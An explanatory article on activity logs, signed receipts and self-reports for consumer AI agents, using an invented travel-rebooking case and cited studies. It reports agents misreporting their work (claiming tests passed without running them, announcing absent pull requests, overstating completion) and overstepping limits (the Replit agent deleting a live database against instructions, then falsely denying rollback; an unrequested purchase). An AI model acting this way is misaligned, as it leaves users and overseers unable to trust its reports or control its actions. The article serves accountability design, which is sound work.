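# Activity logs and action receipts for consumer AI agents

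## What a record of an agent's actions contains and what it is for

A consumer AI agent is an AI system that acts in a private person's accounts, apps or browser on that person's instruction. Such agents send email, book travel, buy things and edit files, usually while the user does something else, so the user depends on a record to find out what the agent did. That record can be a complete technical log, a receipt for a single purchase, a marked-up document or a one-line message on a phone. These formats hold different information, and a user who wants to cancel a booking needs different information from one who wants a refund from an airline.

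OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a typical set of parts for such an agent: a remote browser, a terminal for running code, and connectors to outside applications such as Google Drive. Several companies can therefore be involved in one action. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls the company that runs the agent and serves it to users the *deployer*, and the company behind a tool or website the *provider*. The deployer can generally see all of the agent's output, while a provider such as an airline sees only the requests that reach its own booking system. Both can record the same rebooking, but their records will differ.

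### Maria's trip to Lisbon

Maria has a work trip to Lisbon coming up. She tells her agent, "Move my Lisbon trip to the following week and tell whoever needs to know," and goes into a meeting.

The agent makes 42 tool calls. A *tool call* is one operation the agent asks other software to perform, such as reading a page or sending an email. Thirty-one of the calls are reads: the agent opens the old booking, compares flights, looks up the hotel's terms and searches Maria's contacts. Six are drafts or failed attempts. The remaining five change something:

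1. The agent rebooks the flight for a fee of 60 euros. Maria can cancel the new booking free of charge for 24 hours.
2. It changes the hotel dates.
3. It moves the event in her calendar.
4. It emails a client, Ana, about the new dates.
5. It edits an itinerary that Maria shares with her colleagues.

Two of these actions go wrong. Maria has two contacts named Ana, and the agent sends the email to the wrong one. The itinerary edit adds the new dates but also deletes a colleague's note about what he cannot eat.

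The five calls on the list are *consequential actions*: tool calls that change something outside the agent's own workspace, such as money, messages, bookings or files. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its *o3 CUA System Card*, a safety document for a later version of its browser agent Operator. It wants the model to ask for confirmation before finalising "actions that affect the state of the world", such as a purchase or an email. Confirmation might not have helped Maria, because if the agent had asked "Send this to Ana?", she would probably have said yes.

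Her two errors are ordinary. Sherwood News reported that when OpenAI tested the original Operator on 100 sample tasks, the agent made a consequential mistake, such as emailing the wrong person, 13% of the time. Operator dates from January 2025, so that rate is out of date, but similar incidents are easy to find. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 publicly reported failures. In one, an Alexa speaker recorded a Portland couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The couple found out when the recipient told them. In another, a user asked Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop and could not see which files the agent was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.

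*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes experiments similar to the case of the two Anas, in which a second record also matched the user's request. In one set-up, where the action could be undone, 12 agents went ahead, and 11 of them told the user about the second match in at most half of the runs in which they acted. When the action was an irreversible cancellation, one model mentioned the second match in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but only in its final message, after the cancellation had gone through.

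### One action in eight formats

The fullest record is the *trace*, which covers one task step by step and includes the reads, the failed attempts and the agent's comments. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) gives its contents as the agent's actions, what the environment returned, and the agent's reasoning, mistakes included. (That paper uses "receipts" for whatever the environment returns, a wider sense than the one below.)

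An *activity log* is the stored record of an agent's tool calls. The software that runs the agent writes it, rather than the model, and the software's designers decide what goes in. In *WebChallenger* (2026), a research agent that operates websites, the software adds a line such as "Clicked" plus the name of the button after each successful action. It writes the line afterward because some details, such as the text that ended up in a form field, do not exist earlier. It does not record failed actions, which keeps the history short but means a reader cannot tell from it that the agent first tried something else. The model adds a stated reason to each step, so this kind of history mixes an activity log with the agent's commentary.

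A *self-report* is the agent's message to the user about what it did. The model writes this message and can omit or misstate things.

A *receipt* records one action: what the agent did, to what, when, on whose instruction and with what result. A *receiver-signed receipt* is issued and signed by the service that carried out the action, such as an airline, rather than by the agent or its operator. A *timeline* lists the agent's actions across several tasks and accounts in chronological order. A *diff* shows what was added, removed or changed between two versions of a document or account. A *notification* is an unrequested message to the user about an action, and a *digest* is a periodic summary of many actions.

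Here is the itinerary edit in each of them, with invented details.

| Format | What Maria would find |
|---|---|
| Trace | Four of 42 entries: the agent opens the itinerary, drafts new text, fails to save it, then saves it, with comments in between |
| Activity log | "14:07:31, edit document, Lisbon itinerary, success", plus the old and new text if the software stores them |
| Self-report | "I've updated the shared itinerary with your new dates." |
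| Receipt | The document's name, the time, Maria's instruction, the result ("saved as version 9") and a link to version 8 |
| Timeline | One line at 14:07, below the email to Ana and above whatever the agent did next in any of her accounts |
| Diff | The old dates struck out, the new dates inserted, and one more line struck out: "Jonas: no shellfish, no nuts" |
| Notification | "Your agent edited Lisbon itinerary" |
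| Digest | "Lisbon trip: 5 changes today" |

Only the diff shows Maria the missing line directly. The trace and the log may well contain it, but she would have to suspect a deletion before she went looking. A diff doesn't help with the email, because a new message has no earlier version to compare it with. A receipt would show her where the email went if it gave the full address and not just "Ana".

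*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls an action *covered* if the record mentions it, and *recoverable* if enough fields survive to reconstruct it. In the paper's example, a log notes a call to a database but leaves out the query and the data that came back. Similarly, the entry "Email sent, 14:05" covers the action but doesn't show which Ana received the message.

### Where the idea comes from

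Much of the current discussion goes back to OpenAI's 2023 paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, which has a section on the "legibility of agent activity". OpenAI argued that the more a user knows of an agent's actions and reasoning, the more easily she can notice that something has gone wrong and intervene, during the task or afterwards. It proposed that deployers give users a ledger of the agent's actions. Because the user doesn't have to approve each step, a ledger can cover more actions without slowing the agent down much. OpenAI added that actions a user can only review afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions she has to approve. It also conceded that users may not have time to read such logs, and suggested using a second AI system to check the first. It left open how a user should pick out the likely mistakes among many actions.

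Chan and colleagues define activity logs as records of certain inputs and outputs of an agent. They propose them mainly for attribution and forensics, so that investigators can trace a harm to its source after an incident. They also mention that a log of how the agent manages its memory may help a user understand the agent. They leave the level of detail open, from high-level summaries to a record of everything, because a more detailed log costs more to keep and reveals more about the user.

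Both lines of work rely on the ability of AI agents, unlike human assistants, to produce detailed records automatically, which *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out. It also says that consumers are unlikely to entrust agents with consequential activities they cannot inspect. According to *The Future of Consumer-Authorized AI Agents*, participants at a workshop held by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab asked for clear explanations of what agents do and for "transparent and traceable interactions". By 2026, international guidance on agent risk recommended that developers provide both kinds of record: logs of each tool call with its parameters and outcome, and interfaces in which end users can inspect what the agent did on their behalf. The guidance treats these as separate properties because an expert may be able to reconstruct an action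 from a log that the person affected cannot understand.

### Noticing, undoing, proving, delegating

*Right to History* (2026), a proposal for verifiable records of agent activity, lists three needs: to know what happened, to prove it to third parties, and to verify that the agent stayed within its authority. For a private user such as Maria, it is more practical to start from what she does with the record. She may want to notice an error, undo it, prove it to someone else, or decide what to delegate next time. A design that suits one of these uses can work poorly for another.

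To notice an error, Maria has to compare what the agent did with what she meant. The record should show her the details that would reveal a mistake, such as Ana's surname and address or the deleted line, without making her look through the 31 reads. When the agent spends money, the amount in the record should come from the merchant. The NZ Herald ran a story about a journalist whose Operator agent bought eggs through the delivery service Instacart without asking. Wang and colleagues put the charge at about $31, but the agent gave the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout screen obscured some of the fees. Speed matters most for noticing errors, and the deadline depends on the action. Maria has perhaps a few minutes before the wrong Ana reads the email, but she has until somebody books a restaurant to restore the dietary note.

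Incident reports often describe errors that were discovered late. Wang and colleagues found that in 152 of 695 incidents, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. In 38, users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next. The categories overlap, and the counts include only incidents that became public, so they don't measure how often agents fail.

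Undoing an action requires different fields: a booking reference, the previous version of the document, the cost of reversal and the time at which the option expires. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a chronological log with an "Undo" button beside each reversible action. Where an action can't be undone, as with a sent email, the interface should make that clear and offer the next best thing, such as a follow-up message. Maria would send a correction to one Ana and a new email to the other. She can cancel the flight for free only within 24 hours, so a weekly digest would reach her too late. Restoring the previous version of the itinerary would bring back the dietary note but also the old dates. She needs to reverse one line of the edit and keep the rest, which she can't do from a record that contains only "document edited".

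Some actions destroy the data needed to undo them. Wang and colleagues describe a Google coding agent that was supposed to clear one project's cache but deleted a whole drive partition, using a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Recovery largely failed. A record helps undo an action only if the software saved the previous state before the agent acted.

Changing the record does not change the world either. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* describes an experiment that paused agents at 319 points after they had stored a wrong value, then edited the record to show that they had entered the correct one, while the stored value stayed wrong. The agents then got 44% of their remaining targets right, compared with 50% when the record was left alone. So if Maria tells her agent about the dietary note, the log should show the note as restored only once it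 is back in the document.

A record can serve as proof to other people. Jonas may ask who deleted his note, or the airline may dispute that Maria cancelled within the 24 hours. A friendly summary does little to settle such an argument. Maria needs exact times, the airline's confirmation number, the wording of her instruction, and some reason for the other side to believe the record. The record is more believable if it has *integrity*, meaning that no entry was altered after it was written, and *completeness*, meaning that every action has an entry. A log can have integrity and still be incomplete, because an embarrassing action may never have been recorded.

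Drafts and failed attempts, which only get in Maria's way on the afternoon itself, can be decisive in a later dispute. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and sends it with human approval. An auditor who has only the final email cannot tell whether the agent met no policy check or tried to get around one. They also show that a single missing field can make a whole class of questions undecidable, however many events the log contains. For example, a log with no field for the user's approval cannot establish whether she gave it. Proof can usually wait for days or weeks, so this record can be slow and long, but it must still exist when the dispute begins.

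Deciding what to delegate next time takes even longer. Maria can learn very little about her agent from one receipt. She needs to review many tasks together, including both the successes and the mistakes discovered later. Otherwise, she could mistake a month without obvious problems for evidence that the agent is reliable. Wang and colleagues warn that people stop supervising when nothing seems to go wrong, and that permissions stay in place after the reasons for granting them no longer apply.

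The most important field for this purpose records whose instruction the agent followed. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026) distinguishes between an email sent because the user endorsed it and one sent because the agent inferred a wish from indirect evidence, and finds that a plain sequence of tool calls does not record the difference. Maria asked the agent to move the trip, but she never mentioned Ana or the itinerary. The agent inferred those from "whoever needs to know". If her records separated the two cases, she might see after a few months that the agent handles the bookings she asks for well enough but makes mistakes when it chooses whom to tell. She could then let it rebook flights on its own and have it show her the full address before it writes to anyone.

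## Why the agent's own summary is not enough

When Maria comes out of her meeting, she will probably find a message such as "All done! Your Lisbon trip is now a week later, I've told Ana, and your calendar and the shared itinerary are up to date." The model wrote this message, which is short and mostly true. It contains two errors, and Maria can find them only by comparing the message with a record the model didn't write.

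### Three authors

An agent's action can leave records by three authors: the model, the software that runs the model, and the service that received the action.

The model works from the text it is given, which includes Maria's instruction, the results of the tool calls and its own earlier messages. Only the model can explain a choice, for example that it took "whoever needs to know" to include Ana. But nothing ensures that its summary matches what happened. Agents also often pass parts of a task to other agents, called subagents, so some of the model's information may be second-hand. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to the user without checking them.

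The software records each tool call as it happens, with its parameters and the response. It has no information about what Maria wanted, and "success" in its log may only mean that a click went through.

The service has a record of the result. The airline can tell whether Maria has a ticket for the new date and what she paid, and if it signs its record, she can prove where the record came from. However, the airline has never seen her instruction and knows nothing about the hotel. Similarly, the mail provider would see the message to the wrong Ana as a normal delivery. Services also make mistakes, such as charging twice, and the airline is itself a party in any dispute with Maria over the booking.

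*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test run in which these records disagreed. An agent was booking flights on a website. Twice it clicked, waited, and announced a result without taking the snapshot that would have shown it the resulting page. It then created two events in a real Google Calendar, with a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete. The record of tool calls shows that the snapshots were missing, but only the airline could confirm whether the booking existed. A user who checked her calendar would have found what looked like independent confirmation, but the entries came from the same unverified claim.

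For similar reasons, *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), a test of personal agents, grades both what the agent said and the final state of every simulated business and mailbox.

The agent's own account is sometimes more informative than a log of its clicks. *SEAM* (2026), which tests whether agents notice hazards while operating websites, describes a run in which an agent dispatched a van with 1,150 kg of cargo, although its limit was 800 kg. A log of the clicks alone would show an ordinary, successful dispatch. The agent told the user that the van was overloaded, but only after the dispatch had gone through.

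### How much of the log reaches the report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of an agent's work its self-report mentions. They used a public collection of 5,851 sessions, with 355,942 tool calls, in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. For each session they compared the plan the agent had stated, the log of its tool calls and its final message. Their main measure is *omission*, the share of the log that the report leaves out:

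Om(L, R) = 1 − |{a ∈ L : some claim in R matches a}| / |L|

Here L is the log, a is one entry in it, and R is the report, split into separate claims. An omission of 0 means the report refers to every action. Across the 5,115 sessions that had both records, the average omission was 0.906, so on average a report referred to about one action in eleven.

They also gave a language model the report alone and asked it to list the types of action the text implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. They scored each list against the log with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were correct with the share of logged actions that were listed. The average was 0.202. Roughly speaking, the model recovered a fifth of the log, and only as types of action, without the files or commands involved.

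Both figures look worse than they are because the method matches each claim to at most one action. "I read the configuration files" counts as one action even if the agent opened twelve files. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Four claims can cover at most four of 59 actions, so omission is at least 93% however good the report is. The recovery score is limited in the same way, since four correct actions out of 59 give an F1 of 0.13. Omission is also a poor indicator of the quality of the work. It was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

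Two parts of the study relied on a language model, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked both by hand. The first part extracted planned steps from the agent's messages. In 50 passages, 138 of the 171 extracted steps were in the text, and the overall F1 was 0.814, above the 0.75 threshold they had set in advance.

The second step failed. It used a language model to decide whether the log supported a claim when simple rules, such as matching a file name, didn't settle the question. On 99 claims, the model agreed with the hand coding only 56% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.185. The model labeled 67% of the claims as supported, compared with 36% in the hand coding. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from their figure of 35.3% unsupported claims. They keep the omission figure, although this step handled more than half of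 the claims behind it, because they argue that a lenient judge can only make omission look smaller. Leniency does have that effect, but their argument overlooks the rule of one action per claim, which makes omission look larger.

The individual cases are more worrying than the averages. In one report, an agent stated "All tests pass" when it had only searched the text of the test files without running any tests. In another, an agent announced a new pull request (a proposal to merge code), but the log contained no command that would create one.

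The study's last finding is that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log, with a correlation of 0.55. Suppose Maria's agent had planned to change her hotel dates, found the hotel full and booked a different one. In a report that drifted in this way, the agent would tell her that it had changed the dates. However, the study compared only sequences of action types, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say it does not show that the reports were inaccurate about outcomes. Part of the correlation probably comes from the index itself, because a report can come out closer to the plan than to the log only if the agent departed from the plan. When an agent carries out every planned step in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan is also in the log.

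### A better measure for Maria's summary

Maria's agent made 42 tool calls, five of them consequential. A summary that lists only those five omits 88% of the calls, which is close to the average in the study, but it includes everything Maria needs to check. A summary that lists only the 31 page reads omits just 26% of the calls, but it is useless to her because it leaves out all five consequential ones.

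Omission is more useful as a measure if L contains only consequential actions. A second measure should count claims that no record supports, because a summary can include all five actions and still contain something untrue.

| Summary | Omission, whole log | Consequential actions left out | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the five consequential actions | 88% | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Lists the 31 reads | 26% | 5 of 5 | 0 |
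| Names the five and adds "Ana has agreed to the new dates" | 88% | 0 of 5 | 1 |

Even the first summary can hide both of Maria's errors, for example if it reads "I emailed Ana and added the new dates to the itinerary". A stricter count would treat an action as reported only if the summary gave the details that reveal the error, here Ana's full address and the deleted line. By that count, the sentence leaves out both actions.

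Unsupported claims are harder to count automatically, as the failed validation step shows. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 claims, or 69.3%, as overstated success. The largest subtype is overstated completeness. In one example, an agent's changes worked locally, but the agent had not finished delivering them because it had not pushed them to the contributor's own copy of the project. In another, an agent assured the user that a program would start without hanging, although the agent's test had not used the program's actual services. Both agents had done real work but claimed results that went beyond it, so a tool that checks only whether an agent did something relevant would accept both claims.

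*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to what Maria needs: whether a second AI system, a monitor, can pick out the decisions a user ought to check and point to the evidence for them. For one part of the test, the researchers took 100 real coding sessions in which the user had objected to something the agent did, cut each session off before the objection, and asked the monitor to find the decision that led to it. Eight models scored between 0.26 and 0.61 on the three measures, with or without the researchers' tool for organising the evidence. The same test could grade an agent's summary, but it includes only decisions that a user noticed and complained about.

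### What users report

Most evidence on false summaries comes from people who caught one. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) draws on 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026. A language model searched the posts for cases in which an agent had not handled a task as its user expected, and found 6,623 in 4,367 posts. The paper sorts these failures into 23 categories in seven groups, which range from ignored instructions to leaked information.

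In 679 cases, or 10.3%, the agent misreported its own actions. One user found that an agent had not changed one of the 15 files it said it had changed. These cases belong to a wider category, misrepresentation, which accounts for 17.3% and also includes false statements about files, sources or the agent's own tools. For example, one agent told its user it couldn't send email although it had a Gmail connection. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites a separate analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the problems found.

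These are all shares of failures, so Maria can't use them to work out how often a summary is false. The Reddit figures aren't a good guide to how common each failure is either. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered themselves, the resulting ranking had almost no correlation with the Reddit ranking (0.03).

In the same study, each participant read short scenarios for five of the 23 categories and rated how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Participants tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing across the categories. They rated misreported actions as both serious and hard to notice. These ratings are opinions about written scenarios from 14 to 17 people per category, and nearly half came from people who had never experienced the failure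 in question. The study did not test whether participants would have noticed a false report. Some may also have rated a failure as serious because they expected to miss it.

Both samples lean heavily toward coding. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied only coding, several of the Reddit communities are about coding tools, and 45% of the 73 participants were software engineers. The rates may differ for travel and email. Programmers also have better ways to check an agent's work. One participant in the study by Mittal and colleagues reported now always reviewing the changed lines of code instead of trusting the agent's summary. Maria can check the itinerary in a similar way, but for the email she has only the sent message and her own knowledge of which Ana she meant.

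### The Replit database

One well-documented false report comes from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit, a service where people create software by instructing an AI agent. After nine days the agent deleted the app's live database, although Lemkin had repeatedly told it not to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. SaaStr published its own account, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post quoted by Fortune (2025).

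Lemkin then wanted to know whether he could get the data back. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reproduces his 19 July post saying that the rollback did work. Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually, so the accounts differ on the method, but both show that the agent was wrong.

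Replit's documentation also contradicted the agent. According to the quick-start guide, which The Stack quoted, a rollback also reverses "any database changes". SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion, but its account also contains a simpler explanation for the false advice, which is that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and answered without being able to check.

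The answer was available from the software. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes snapshots that the system takes automatically while the agent works, including snapshots of connected databases. A list of these beside the agent's message would have shown Lemkin that he had something to restore. According to SaaStr, Replit later gave the agent access to the documentation. That should improve such answers, but users still depend on the model for them.

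When Lemkin questioned the agent, it also said it had "panicked". News reports repeated this widely, but it is another self-report and is no more reliable than the claim about the rollback. No log entry could confirm it.

Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged what the agent told him. Users can do that only if they have another source to check. For example, if the agent tells Maria that she can no longer cancel her flight, she needs the deadline from the airline before she gives up on cancelling.

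### What to tie a summary to

The summary is still worth keeping because it is short and people read it. Maria has a minute between meetings and won't read 42 log entries on her phone. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which developers described relying on summaries and spot checks, as well as Microsoft-led research in which users found raw traces cumbersome to check. A summary can also include the agent's reasons and doubts, which the other two records lack.

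The summary should stay, but the model should not have sole control over its contents. The software can pick out the consequential actions in the log and require the summary to account for each one. It can fill in names, addresses and amounts from the tool calls and the services' responses, so that the model cannot shorten an address to "Ana". Each statement about an action should link to that action's log entry.

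A statement about a result should link to evidence of that result. "The flight is booked" should link to the airline's confirmation, because a log entry for the click on "Confirm" only shows that the agent tried. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the interface mark any claimed outcome that no logged action verifies. With that marking, the user in the flight-booking test would have read that the agent had clicked through the booking but had no confirmation that it succeeded.

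Maria's message might then look like this, with invented details:

- Flight moved to the following week for 60 euros. Airline confirmation received, free cancellation until 14:02 tomorrow.
- Hotel dates changed, confirmed by the hotel.
- Calendar event moved.
- New dates emailed to Ana Duarte at her university address. The agent chose this recipient.
- Shared itinerary edited: new dates added, one line by Jonas deleted.

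This is not much longer than the original message, but it makes the deleted line easy to notice, along with the fact that the agent chose the recipient itself. Maria can recognize that Ana Duarte is the wrong Ana as soon as she sees the surname, but the software cannot detect the mistake because every record lists Ana Duarte as the recipient.

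## Receipts for single actions

Each line of that message can link to a receipt, the record of that one action. Maria will probably get other messages about her flight that resemble a receipt but omit some of its contents. An approval prompt ("Rebook for 60 euros?") appears before the action, so it shows only what the agent proposed. The airline's order confirmation shows the new booking and the price, but it would look the same if Maria had changed the flight herself or if the agent had misunderstood her. A log line such as "14:02:10, submit form, success" gives the operation and the time but may leave out the flight, the price and the cancellation deadline.

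An approval prompt can become useful evidence if someone other than the agent stores the answer and what it covered. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented case in which a company claims that a person approves every external email. For one email, the company's authorization server, which issues permissions, logged an employee's approval of that recipient and attachment, and the mail gateway logged the delivery four seconds later. For another, the only sign of approval was a confirmation that the agent's own chat window had logged. Zhao counts the second email as a violation of the company's policy, provided the server's log is complete.

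A private user has no authorization server, but if Maria taps "Yes" on a prompt, her receipt should still contain the exact values on the screen at that moment. The entry "Approved by user" is of little use if the prompt showed only the name "Ana".

### The flight change, field by field

Here is a full receipt for the flight, with invented details.

| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
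| Instruction | "Move my Lisbon trip to the following week and tell whoever needs to know," Maria, 3 November 2026, 13:58 | The software's copy of the chat |
| Action | Flight changed | The tool call |
| Target | Booking QX7T2L: outbound flight moved from 17 to 24 November, return flight from 19 to 26 November | The airline |
| Amount | 60 euros, card ending in 4417 | The airline |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:02 (UTC+1) | The airline |
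| Result | Confirmed, new ticket issued | The airline |
| How to undo it | Cancel on the airline's booking page, free of charge. This does not restore the old flight | The fare conditions |
| Until when | 4 November 2026, 14:02 (UTC+1) | The fare conditions |

The instruction should appear in Maria's own words. If the agent paraphrases it as "User asked to change flight and notify Ana", the receipt won't show that Maria never mentioned Ana. The target should include both the old and the new value, because Maria can't tell from "24 November" alone whether the agent moved the trip by one week or two.

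The software needs more than two possible values for the result. The airline may have confirmed the change or only accepted a request that an employee will look at tomorrow, or the agent may have clicked a button and received no answer. If the software labels all of these "success", Maria could set off for the airport without a ticket.

The entry on undoing the action should describe what Maria gets back. In this example, she would lose both flights and have to book again, but "free cancellation" suggests she could return to her original flight. The deadline needs a date and a time zone, since "within 24 hours" is ambiguous when the receipt arrives late or the traveller crosses a border.

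If Maria cancels, the software should issue a new receipt that refers to this one. Editing the old receipt to read "cancelled" would erase the evidence that she had a confirmed booking, and she may need that evidence if the airline charges her anyway.

### The arguments that determine the effect

A tool call consists of an operation and its *arguments*, the values the agent supplies. For an email, the arguments are the recipient, the subject, the text and any attachments. Maria's agent chose the right operation but got one argument wrong, so a receipt without arguments can't show the mistake.

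Zhao finds this gap in a draft standard called AIMS, short for AI Identity Management System. The draft has a list of seven minimum fields for audit records, and the list leaves out arguments that determine an action's effect, such as a recipient. Kasselman (2026) and five co-authors, who work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and Okta, had posted an earlier version of the draft in June. Its seven fields might look like this for Maria's email:

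| Minimum field | Entry for the email |
|---|---|
| Agent | Maria's agent, with its identifier |
| Person it acts for | Maria |
| Tool or resource | Mail account |
| Action requested and authorization decision | Send email, allowed |
| Time and request identifier | 14:05, request 8841 |
| Risk assessment that influenced the decision | Normal |
| Permissions withdrawn later, and the reason | None |

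All seven entries would be the same if the agent had written to the right Ana. An auditor reading them would correctly conclude that Maria's agent had permission to send email and used it, but couldn't tell that the email went to the wrong Ana.

The draft's list is a minimum, meant mainly to show which agent used which permission. A deployer can add fields, and the request identifier may lead an investigator to the mail provider's own record. But if a company logs only the minimum fields, its log will not show this mistake. Zhao suggests adding the exact arguments to the minimum, and points out that OWASP, a software security nonprofit, already asks developers for this in its list of agent security risks.

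Other proposals exclude arguments to protect privacy. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines receipts for decisions to allow or refuse a tool call and forbids raw tool arguments in them. However, an optional field can hold the first 256 characters of the tool's input, which is hard to reconcile with that ban. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) provides a field for details of the action but advises developers to keep message texts and personal data out of it, because companies store receipts for years and export them to auditors.

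That advice makes sense for a company that gives thousands of receipts to outsiders, but Maria reads her own receipts and already has both Anas in her contacts. She needs the full address in plain text. The software can hide the address in any copy she gives to someone else.

A designer can decide which arguments a receipt needs by asking whether a different value would change who or what the action affects. By this test, a receipt for a purchase would include the quantity and the delivery address as well as the price. A receipt for a deleted file would include the full path, because two folders can both contain a "Photos" folder. A receipt for a calendar event would include the guest list, since moving an event may send every guest a message. The text of an email also passes the test but is too long for a receipt, which can link to the sent message instead.

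AIMS and the two receipt proposals are all Internet-Drafts, working documents posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the organisation behind many internet standards. Posting a draft does not require the IETF's approval, and drafts expire after six months unless updated. The IETF's status record for the June version of Farley's draft classifies it as an individual submission and shows no path to publication as a standard. Sahu's draft is also an individual submission. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) describes another log format for agents and gives its intended status as "Standards Track", but this label states only the author's aim. AIMS is further along because an IETF working group has taken it up, but it is still a draft. A company that advertises "IETF receipts" in 2026 is therefore using a format that the IETF has not endorsed.

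### Signatures and hash chains

Most of these proposals protect receipts with two techniques, hashes and digital signatures.

A *hash* is a fixed-length code that a program calculates from a piece of data. With SHA-256, the hash function used in these drafts, changing one character produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same code. To create a *digital signature*, the signer signs the data with a private key, which they keep secret. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that data.

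A valid signature doesn't show that the data are true, because the agent's software can record the wrong amount and sign it. Farley warns against taking the public key from the receipt itself, because a forger can write a false receipt, sign it with a new key and enclose the matching public key. Maria's app has to get the key through a separate channel, such as the deployer's website.

A signature on each receipt protects that receipt but not the collection, because someone could delete one without affecting the others. To prevent this, the software can link the receipts in a *hash chain*. In Sahu's version, it takes these steps for each new receipt:

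1. It writes down the action, the details, the result and the time.
2. It calculates the hash of the previous receipt, including that receipt's signature, and adds it to the new one.
3. It signs the new receipt together with the hash from step 2.
4. It appends the signed receipt to the log.

Three of Maria's receipts would form the chain below. Real hashes have 64 characters, so these are shortened and invented.

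| Receipt | Content | Hash of the previous receipt | Hash of this receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Flight changed, 60 euros, 14:02 | none | a3f1 |
| Email | New dates sent to Ana Duarte's university address, 14:05 | a3f1 | 77c0 |
| Itinerary | Shared itinerary saved as version 9, 14:07 | 77c0 | e92b |

Suppose someone without the private key wants to hide the mistake and changes the address in the email receipt. The signature on that receipt no longer matches. Its hash also changes, say to 5d08, while the itinerary receipt still contains the old hash, 77c0. If the person deletes the email receipt instead, the itinerary receipt contains a hash that matches no receipt in the log. In both cases, a program that checks the chain finds where it breaks. Maria's app can run this check for her and warn her if it fails.

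An app can attach a genuine receipt to the wrong statement, for example by linking "Hotel dates changed" to the receipt for the calendar. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, address this by including in each receipt the exact sentence the user saw, its position in the agent's answer and a hash of the run that produced it. They made 1,280 substitutions, such as attaching a receipt to another claim or another run, and their check detected 1,275. They detected only about 18% of the swapped claims when they tested them against an ordinary citation and a separate log.

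Their check establishes that a statement and its evidence belong together, but not that the evidence supports the statement. A simple test of shared words accepted all 16 misleading claims that the researchers designed to fool it. The method also relies on the software that runs the agent to record events correctly.

### Dropped entries and outside witnesses

A hash chain protects the integrity of a log but can't establish that the log is complete. The deployer, who holds the private key, can remove the email receipt from Maria's log and reseal what is left:

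| Receipt | Content | Hash of the previous receipt | Hash of this receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Flight changed, 60 euros, 14:02 | none | a3f1 |
| Itinerary | Shared itinerary saved as version 9, 14:07 | a3f1 | 1b66 |

The deployer has replaced 77c0 with a3f1 in the itinerary receipt and signed it again. Every signature and every hash in the new chain is correct, and nothing in it points to an email. Removing the last receipt is even easier because no later receipt contains its hash, so even someone without the private key can do it. And if the software never made a receipt for the email, nobody has to remove anything. Sahu acknowledges all these limits and concludes that such a log can support the claim that nobody altered it after writing, but not the claim that it shows everything the agent did. (Resealing weakens even the claim about alterations, which holds only against people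 who don't have the key.)

An outside *witness*, a party the deployer doesn't control, makes resealing detectable by regularly recording the number of receipts in the log and the hash of the latest one. Suppose the witness stored "3 receipts, e92b" at 14:10. The resealed log has two receipts and ends in 1b66, so it doesn't match. The witness learns nothing about Maria's trip, because neither the number nor the hash reveals the receipts' content. The witness could be another company, a public log, or Maria's own phone, if the phone stores the values before anyone has a reason to tamper.

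The protection starts only when the witness receives a value. A deployer that sends one every night can still rewrite the afternoon's receipts before then. The witness also can't detect an email that never had a receipt, because it would store "2 receipts, 1b66" and the receipts would later match that value.

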